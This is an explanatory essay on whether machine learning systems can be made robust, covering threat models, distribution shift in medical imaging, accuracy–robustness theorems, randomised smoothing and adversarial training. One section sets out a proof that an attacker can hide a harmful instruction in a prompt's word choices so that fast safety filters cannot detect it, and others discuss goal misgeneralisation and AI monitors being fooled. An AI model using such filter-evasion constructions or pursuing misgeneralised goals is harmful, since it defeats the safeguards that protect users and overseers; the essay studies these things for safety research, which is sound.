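# Whether machine learning systems can be made robust, and what the answer implies for forecasts of advanced AI

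## What robustness means and where researchers disagree

Robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs differ from its training data, or when somebody has chosen them to make it fail. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is used in image recognition, chatbots and the "agents" that now edit code or handle refunds for companies. Engineers can show that an aircraft's control systems have an extremely low chance of failure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University notes that modern machine learning comes with no such guarantee, so a system may fail in a situation that nobody foresaw.

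Researchers disagree about what robustness covers. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) used the word to mean resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and "Black Swan" events, which are rare shocks outside past experience. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI Robustness* also covers a system's goal, which has to stay intact, along with its skills, when the system moves to a new environment.

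### Shifts, attacks and threat models

A distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained on and the mix it meets in use, such as a change in the patients' ages, the scanner or how common the disease is. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of medical-imaging systems, including one of a neck-fracture detector. The detector correctly cleared 94% of people without a fracture in its original tests but only 70% among older trauma patients, while the share of real fractures it caught hardly changed. The detector study was small (50 fracture cases and 50 others), and the way it selected patients carried a high risk of bias. The median loss across the six studies was much milder, about 0.03 in AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork.

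An older study shows how a shift in data can hurt a model that seemed to work well. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same places and 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one training hospital and about 1% from the other, and networks could tell the two hospitals' images apart more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network could therefore have achieved much of its apparent accuracy by recognising the hospital, which would not help it detect pneumonia elsewhere.

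An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a system fail, often by slightly changing an ordinary input, whereas nobody in those hospitals wanted the system to fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention malware that a criminal rewrites until a learned detector passes it as harmless, though it still does its damage. They also mention the much-repeated case of a self-driving car that misreads a doctored road sign, and admit that real attackers may have little financial reason to bother.

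A threat model states what an attacker knows, what the attacker may change, what resources the attacker has, and what counts as success. In a common threat model for image classifiers, the attacker has full access to the network, may shift each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, and succeeds if the network then names the wrong object. Carlini and colleagues want defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture always succeeds. Success rates also don't carry over from one threat model to another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training and a visible patch that degrades performance, for which the same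 success rate would measure different risks.

### Two formulas and ten images

The standard notation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Slightly simplified, it reads:

Ordinary risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Robust risk = E[ max over d in S of L(f(x + d), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, y is the right answer for it, and f(x) is the answer the system f gives. L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E is the expected value, the average over all the pairs of x and y that the system might be given, weighted by how often each occurs. In the second formula, d is a change added to the input, S is the set of changes that the threat model allows, and "max" selects the change that gives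 the largest loss. The max is inside the average because the attacker sees each input before choosing how to alter it. The formula for ordinary risk also covers distribution shift, with the average taken over a different mix of cases.

Suppose a classifier looks at ten photographs and labels nine correctly. An attacker may then make any allowed change to each one.

| Photographs | Untouched | Under the worst allowed change |
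|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong |

The system's clean accuracy is 90%, meaning it gets 90% of ordinary inputs right. Its robust accuracy is 50%, meaning it still gets half of them right under the strongest allowed attack. With the 0-or-1 loss, the two risks are 0.1 and 0.5. The robustness gap, the difference between average-case and worst-case performance, is 40 percentage points.

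Ordinary testing can miss that gap entirely. If only one allowed change in a million causes an error on each of the four vulnerable photographs, testing with random noise will almost always leave the score at 90%. Carlini and colleagues make the same point with a system that fails once in a billion tries, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker does not sample at random and may find a harmful change directly.

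Worst-case performance is also harder to measure. A few hundred samples give a fair estimate of an average, but researchers usually can't check every allowed change, so they run the best attack they have and count how many inputs the system still gets right. This can overstate robustness but never understate it. An attack that found only two of the four weak photographs would put robust accuracy at 70%, which is too high. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which researchers design with knowledge of the specific defence they are testing.

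Even a robust risk of zero covers only the changes in S. If S contains only small pixel changes, it does not rule out errors on a rotated photograph. The problem is harder for language models, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. Image attacks are limited to small pixel changes because swapping the cat in a photograph for a dog also changes the right answer, so it is not an interesting attack. No similar limit applies to a request for help with a weapon. The model should refuse it in every wording, so S expands to all possible text, and people have to judge case by case whether a reply was harmful. The outer average is also much less useful, since one success may be all the attacker needs.

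### Failing at a task and succeeding at the wrong one

Both formulas count all kinds of errors alike. A digital assistant that gets stuck on an airline's payment page has failed at its task. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which the assistant handles the credit card correctly but books a flight to the wrong destination. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this second kind, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas a capable system can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

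The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions and then scoring those outcomes. Better predictions make the system less clumsy, but if the scoring is skewed, they also make it better at reaching the wrong outcome. The note *2-D Robustness* had already concluded that more robustness is not always good, and that it would be better for some systems to be completely confused in a new situation than to competently pursue the wrong objective.

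Langosco and colleagues concede that the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart in systems such as image classifiers, which have no evident aim beyond their labels. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) proposes splitting error into bias squared plus variance, which is easier to measure. If a model is asked the same multiple-choice question many times and keeps choosing the same wrong option, the error is mostly bias, which the paper likens to pursuit of a wrong objective. If its answers vary widely, the error is mostly variance and looks more like an industrial accident. The measure is useful but imprecise, because a model that has simply learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer every time.

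### How robust is robust enough

Whether a system is robust depends on the standard applied. Under the strictest standard, full resistance to error, no allowed input makes the system go wrong. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal, because the defender must show that no attack works while the attacker needs only one that does. A much lower standard requires that nobody can practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe. It allows mislabelled pictures, rude replies and a bounded amount of fraud. The ten-photograph classifier fails the strict standard. It easily meets the lower one if it sorts holiday photos, but may not if it steers a lorry. The lower standard is the more relevant sense of "solved" for forecasts about advanced AI, since a civilisation can tolerate many small errors.

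Other industries set numerical limits on failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They argue that the more independently an AI system acts, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. For the most advanced AI models, it is still unclear how test results should affect decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that robustness tests often give only partial assurance, and calls for clearer guidance on how organisations should use this evidence when deciding how much risk to accept.

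### Three positions

Researchers who agree on these definitions can still disagree about where robustness will come from. Some researchers expect it to come with general capability, because many failures in strange conditions are plain mistakes and better systems make fewer mistakes. The pneumonia network failed because it could rely on a surface cue, and broader training makes fewer such cues useful. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images, which gives some reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Robustness to faults and rewordings generally improved with model size, as did safety and the match between stated confidence and actual success. In the customer-service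 tasks, the most capable model from each company followed the rules best.

Others think systems become robust only where people work to make them so, as with secure software. Across the 24 months of model releases that Rabanser and colleagues studied, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, which the researchers took as a sign that developers had trained for them. Consistency between runs improved little, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. The tests did not include deliberate attacks, but effort appears to help against those too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting with participants from 13 countries, says developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their models' safeguards.

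The most pessimistic view is that current methods cannot make machine learning systems robust, however hard people try. The best evidence for this view comes from the pixel problem, which has clear rules, an obvious measure of success and automatic attacks for defenders to train against. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues judged that secure networks were within reach, although their best network for CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, got only 46% right under their strongest attacks. Years later, Rando and colleagues still describe the problem as largely unsolved. Defenders of language models have none of those advantages. Harm has no formal definition, attackers face no natural limit, and people still find worse inputs than automated search does, so defenders cannot simply generate the strongest attacks and train on them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research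 Priorities* cites one competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial systems.

A person can hold different positions about different threats. They might expect more capable models to handle images from unfamiliar scanners but doubt that any existing method will stop a determined attacker. The standard for robustness matters just as much, because image classifiers could remain vulnerable to adversarial pixel changes for decades without anyone being able to use that weakness to cause a catastrophe.

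Whether machine learning systems can be made robust affects forecasts of when transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive. Benchmarks mostly report average success, so if the robustness gap stays wide, scores will overstate how much work firms are willing to give AI without a person checking it. Transformative AI could then arrive later than the scores suggest. Robustness also matters for safety, because many plans for controlling advanced AI use one AI system to train, judge or inspect another, which gives little protection if the second system can fool the first.

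## What mathematical results show about the limits of robustness

No theorem rules out robust machine learning in general. The known limits apply to particular kinds of data, models and attackers. Mathematicians have also proved some guarantees of robustness. What these results imply for current AI depends on whether large models and real attackers satisfy the results' assumptions.

### The cost in accuracy

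*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Every example has a label, +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite value otherwise. Each of the other features is weak, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1.

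Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them has the right sign only 62% of the time. Averaging all 100 keeps the mean at 0.3 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 can move the weak features' mean from 0.3 to −0.3, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, which cuts accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature keeps its sign, because a value of 1 drops only to 0.4. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Its robustness tax, the accuracy it gives up when there is no attack, is 4.87 percentage points. With more weak features, much smaller attacks do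 the same damage. Ten thousand features with a mean of 0.03 also give 99.87% accuracy, but a shift of 0.06 cuts it to 0.13%.

The general result covers every possible classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability p, the classifier's clean error rate is e, and the attacker can shift each feature by twice the weak mean, then:

Robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The averaging classifier has an error rate of 0.135%, so its robust accuracy can be at most about 2.6%, and it is 0.13%. The strong-feature classifier has an error rate of 5%, so its robust accuracy can be at most 95%, and it is exactly 95%.

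The multiplier arises because an attacker can make a positive example with a correct strong feature statistically identical to an untouched negative example with an incorrect one. A classifier must treat the two alike, so if it gets one right it gets the other wrong, and the attacked examples are 19 times as common.

Neither more data nor a better network can help here, because the limit comes from the data distribution. The training method still matters, though. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains the system on examples that are attacked anew as it learns, gives 95% on both.

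How much accuracy a robust classifier loses depends on how often the strong feature is right. If it were right 99.9% of the time, a classifier could rely on it alone and lose almost no accuracy. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, therefore checked whether real pictures resemble the constructed problem. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest change in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031. After they removed a handful of duplicate and very noisy images, the smallest distance between classes was at least three times the attack size in all four datasets they examined.

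Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest examples, so an attacker who can move an input by less than half the gap between classes can't change the answer. The proof applies to photographs in general only if unseen ones are as well separated as those in the datasets. It also gives no practical way to learn the classifier from limited data. The robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much better on training images than on new ones, so the researchers attributed the observed trade-off between accuracy and robustness to those methods.

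This reply is convincing for small pixel changes. The trade-off is real for some data, but it probably isn't what limits image classifiers. Neither result applies directly to language models, because their attackers are not limited to small changes. A language model can refuse reliably only if it recognises something in a forbidden request that the attacker cannot remove without giving up the goal.

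### The cost in data

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose points form overlapping clouds in a space with many features. They set the noise so that a learner needs only one labelled example, used as a template, to get at most 1% error on unperturbed inputs. The template is badly wrong on individual features, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier combines thousands of them.

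An attacker can shift all the badly learned features at once. To withstand shifts of size s, the learner needs on the order of s²√D examples, where D is the number of features. For a fixed s, 100 times as many features require about 10 times as much data. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning algorithm needs at least on the order of s²√D/log D examples. With fewer, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

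Some other kinds of data don't require the extra training examples. In a second problem, every feature is either +1 or −1, and the learner can round each altered value back to the nearer of the two before classifying the input. One example is then enough again. Adding this rounding step to an ordinary network brought it close to the best robustness then known against moderate attacks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose images are nearly black and white.

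In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. This appears to contradict the preceding result, but it concerns the worst case over all possible data. The bound depends on the VC dimension v of a family of classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some member of the family is perfectly robust, on the order of v/a examples are enough to reduce robust error to a. Ordinary learning also needs on the order of v/a examples in its worst case.

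The two results are compatible. For linear classifiers, v is about D, so the worst-case guarantee already requires far more than the √D examples that robust learning needed in the clouds problem. Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy but robust learning is not.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains many robust classifiers, each on a random subset of about half the examples, and combines their predictions by vote. The full version uses every possible subset, which takes far too much computation to be practical. A sample of subsets is enough, but Montasser, who independently proved part of the same result, showed that some problems still need a number of training runs that grows with another measure of the family, which can be exponentially larger than v. The guarantee is also relative to the family's best robust classifier, so it means little if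 even that classifier is bad.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the performance of a classifier under attack with that of the best possible classifier when there is no attack. In the worst case, part of the gap remains even when the learner knows the data distribution exactly. As attacks get smaller, this part shrinks in proportion to their size for sufficiently smooth problems, and more slowly for rougher ones. Collecting more examples can therefore remove the error that comes from not knowing the distribution, but not all of the error caused by the attack.

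These theorems apply better to pixel attacks than to attacks on chatbots. They assume the set of allowed changes is known, which is unrealistic for text. Hanneke and Shaeiri also assume that training can find the classifier that best withstands all allowed changes to the training examples. The VC dimension of a very large network is so big that a worst-case guarantee offers little practical reassurance.

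### The cost in size

Perhaps large networks become robust because they are large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave this idea a precise form using the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. With a small L, a slight alteration to a picture can only slightly alter the output. For n training examples with D features each, a model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) must satisfy roughly:

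L ≥ √(nD / P)

This holds for a model that fits its training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. A model with 60,000 parameters might be able to fit 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, but its L would be at least about 28. Lowering L to about 1 would take 47 million parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every random input, so one fixed smooth function has only a tiny chance, about e^(−nD/L²), of matching n noisy labels. A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if P is at least about nD/L². Solving for L gives the law.

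Bubeck and Sellke assume that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not enormous and affect the output smoothly, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that the values of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, as they do for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without this condition, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough, with no extra factor of D.

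Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real images in a comparison they call highly speculative. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which implies that a robust classifier needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. Mądry and colleagues' experiments had produced robust digit classifiers with somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, the same reasoning suggested 10 to 100 billion parameters. Researchers were then training networks for robustness on ImageNet with 0.1 to 1 billion.

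The largest models are now as large as this estimate requires, but the law gives only a minimum size, and models above it may still not be robust. A developer can also avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model starts to fit noise. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) supports this approach by proving that fitting noisy data exactly can itself reduce robustness, whatever method is used.

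Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves one connection. Noise sets a minimum error on new data, so a smooth model whose training error is below that minimum must appear more robust on its training data than it is on new data. For example, if noise contributes an average squared error of 0.04, the model fits its training data perfectly, and an attack can move its output by at most 0.1, then the model's average squared error under attack is at least 0.04 − 0.1² = 0.03 higher on new data than on its training data.

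The law applies only loosely to language models. Text is made of discrete words, so there is no natural small step from one request to the next. The law also assumes that a model fits its training data below the noise level, which need not happen when the model sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make a claim aimed directly at language models. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The attacker shifts the mix of tasks by a distance r, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the width of each attention head, a component that decides which earlier parts of the prompt to use. Their bound has this form:

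Worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + A × r × √(D/m) + B × r² / √N + a small remainder

If it holds, the shift a model can safely withstand grows with the square root of the head width m, so doubling that shift requires heads four times as wide. The number of extra examples the model needs under attack grows with r².

The proof covers a one-layer network with a simplified, linear form of attention, applied to regression problems drawn from normal distributions. Even in this simple setting, the proof assumes the crucial role of width. An early step states that the trained model computes ridge regression, a standard statistical formula that does not contain the width, m. If so, a wide model and a narrow one would make the same predictions and be equally robust. The factor √(D/m) enters later, through what Zhang and colleagues call scaling assumptions. They verified the key derivations with the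 proof assistant Lean, but Lean only confirms that conclusions follow from premises.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by giving some of the examples in the prompt false labels. They recorded the largest share of false labels at which each model stayed above 70% accuracy. In one family, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59 as models grew from 0.5 to 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In a version with fewer examples, the share was slightly lower for the 7-billion model (0.57) than for the 3-billion one (0.60). In another family, it was lower for a model with 1.3 billion parameters than for one with 590 million. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are mislabelled is presumably relying on what it learned in training. That ability is useful, but the results are weak support for a theorem about learning from the prompt,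 and they have little to do with deliberate attempts to extract forbidden help.

### Error under distribution shift

Distribution shift can raise a system's error without any attacker. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that a company trains on one group's email and then gives to a new user. They proved that for every classifier in a chosen family:

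Error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½ × divergence + λ

A further term shrinks as the user supplies more unlabelled data. Half the divergence is the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the old and new data. If the filter's old error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the filter's error for the new user is at most 18%.

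One can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell old data from new. In the pneumonia study, networks could tell two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly, so half the divergence between those hospitals would be close to 1, and the bound would allow any error up to 100%. Yet the pneumonia detector did much better than random guessing at a third hospital. When the divergence is large, the bound guarantees nothing, but the actual loss in performance may be modest.

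λ is harder to deal with. It is large when the right answers themselves change, for instance when one user's junk is another's favourite newsletter. No classifier does well on both kinds of data in that case, so training only on the old kind can't be expected to work. Unlabelled data do not reveal the problem. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also found a more hopeful case, in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are often cheap.

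A larger model offers a richer family of classifiers, which is more likely to contain one that does well on both the old and new data. That lowers λ, but the family also contains more pairs of classifiers that disagree on the new data, which raises the divergence. Training on a wider range of material brings the old and new data closer together, which gives some support to the view that robustness to natural shifts will come with general capability. The theorem can't be used to predict how much robustness will improve, because nobody has samples from conditions that have not yet arisen.

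### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a positive guarantee, and it works with a classifier of any size or design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times, run the classifier on every noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, the top answer comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. No change to the input smaller than R can then alter the answer, where:

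R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5 and the top class has probability 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The most fragile classifier consistent with those probabilities has a flat boundary between its two answers. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the input. An attacker has to move the input that far before half the copies cross the boundary and the vote changes. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger guarantee is possible from the probabilities alone. In practice, a program must estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which more copies can reduce.

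R measures ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step scale. Changing every value by 8 steps in a colour picture 224 pixels wide and high covers a distance of about 12. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

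| Certified distance | Correct and certified | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Adding more noise lets certificates cover larger changes but hides more of the picture, which is another form of the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Better classifiers can recognise objects through heavier noise, so general progress can reduce this tradeoff. The method's assumptions therefore fit large current models well. But its threat model is limited to small changes in pixel values, so the certificate does not protect a chatbot from a new argument or an invented story.

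### Filters for language models

Companies often guard a chatbot with one filter that screens requests and another that screens answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that neither kind can work for every possible model. Their main theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and an attacker who can make it produce harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than that model can tell this attacker's prompts from the harmless ones.

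The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle and hides the puzzle in the random word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A fast filter runs out of time and can't detect that there is an instruction. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers commonly believe but haven't proved.

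If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a much slower filter fails. Ball and colleagues also proved that for any language model there is another, about as fast, whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. In that theorem, though, only a hypothetical judge decides what counts as harmful, and the filter cannot consult it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that filtering answers is trivial where harm is easy to recognise. The result is more relevant to cases such as a long business plan that causes damage only when somebody carries it out.

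They concede that the model in their main theorem may be contrived, since a developer has no reason to build a chatbot that decodes puzzles from word choices. But they argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. The theorem's assumption that the filter has less computing power than the model is realistic, because a filter is useful mainly when it needs much less computation than the system it guards. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee for such filters. It leaves open how often a filter stops real attackers and how much work it forces on them, which is what matters under the lower standard of preventing catastrophe.

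The main theorem does not apply if the defender uses a filter with as much computing power as the model, or examines the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues object that such a powerful filter would itself need to be made safe, and that anyone who managed this could use the filter in place of the untrusted model. This argument is weaker than their mathematics, because a system trained only to judge might have just as much computing power and still be unable to do the main model's job.

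### Whether people are a counterexample

People recognise objects accurately, and the tiny changes that make ordinary image classifiers fail hardly affect them. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes the "crocodile conjecture" that no small change to a picture of bananas will make a person see a crocodile, although an attacker can use small changes to make a standard network give any image any chosen label. If the conjecture is right, accurate vision does not have to be vulnerable to such changes.

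Human vision has some similar weaknesses. In experiments in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people briefly saw altered images and had to choose between two wrong labels. They chose the attacker's target more often than the other label, so the alterations did more than degrade the image. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a much stronger effect. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of nine animal categories. Small changes designed with ordinary networks barely affected their answers, but changes designed with adversarially trained networks altered about 90% of them. However, those changes were ten times the size of the ones used to train the networks, and people had no time to look again.

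Some sensitivity to small changes is also correct. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) points out that a thin line drawing over a photograph is a small change in pixel distance but can carry meaning, so a system that sees as people do should respond to it. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle cues that people ignore. If so, human vision may also give up some accuracy for robustness.

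Nobody has measured human robustness in the worst case. Researchers can use a network's internal calculations to search for the most damaging change, but to find one for a person, they have to use a network as a stand-in and hope the result carries over. The evidence still counts strongly against the claim that accurate vision must fail under changes of a few steps per pixel. It is much less informative about whether current training methods can produce the same resistance, because those methods did not produce human vision.

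## Attacks on image classifiers and Go programs

Theory does not settle how robust researchers can make a system in practice. Unusually clear evidence comes from two tasks, classifying small photographs that an attacker has altered and playing the board game Go against an opponent built to find weaknesses. In both, failures are easy to recognise, and researchers can generate as many attacks as their computing power allows.

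### Adversarial training

The formula for robust risk has a maximum inside an average. Adversarial training deals with the maximum first, by searching for the allowed change to each image that most increases the network's loss. It then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the loss on the changed images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used this procedure:

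1. Take a batch of training photographs with their correct labels.
2. Add a random change to every pixel value, of at most 8 steps on the scale of 0 to 255.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss.
4. Move every pixel value 2 steps in the direction that increases the loss.
5. If a value is now more than 8 steps from the original, move it back to the limit.
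6. Carry out steps 3 to 5 seven times in all.
7. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the changed photographs and their original labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

The procedure then repeats with a new batch. In symbols, the inner search and the outer update are:

d ← clip( d + a × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + d), y)), −ε, ε )

w ← w − h × ∇_w L(f(x + d), y)

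Here ε is the largest allowed change (8), a is the size of each search step (2), w stands for the weights and h is a small number that controls how fast they change. Suppose a pixel with an original value of 100 starts the search at 103, and raising it always increases the loss. It moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which clipping reduces to 108. The inner search is called projected gradient descent (PGD) because it does gradient descent on the negative of the loss and "projects" each change back into the allowed range.

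PGD may miss the worst change. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were all similar, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Danskin's theorem gives some theoretical support for the outer update. It shows that the gradient at the worst allowed change gives a direction that lowers the robust risk, if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

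A weak inner search gives poor results. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a single large gradient step, the networks resisted that step but had no resistance to PGD. Networks that were too small gave every image the same label when trained on strong attacks. With the same training, their large CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training.

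Those attackers had full access to the network. Attackers who had to develop their attacks on a substitute network did much less damage. Under a seven-step attack, the target network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the attacker used a copy that had received only ordinary training.

### Defences that hid the gradient

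Many early defences made attacks fail without making networks robust. PGD follows a gradient to find changes to the input that fool the network, and a defence can remove the gradient even though those changes would still fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Defensive distillation, a 2015 defence against adversarial examples, trains a network in a way that makes its raw scores for the different classes very large. When the network converts these scores into probabilities, the results are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A standard attack uses the gradient to change the image, so it fails, and a test counts the image as safe. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke the defence by calculating gradients from the raw scores instead of the probabilities. The following year they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

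Other defences rounded pixel values or altered each image at random before classifying it. Both kinds are open to adaptive attacks. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. An attacker can deal with random alterations by averaging the gradient over many draws.

One check for gradient masking is to give the attack more steps. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) increased the number from 10 to as many as 500, and the accuracy of two of the older defences it used for comparison fell sharply. But extra steps are useless if the gradient is exactly zero, so a thorough test also needs an attack that works without gradients.

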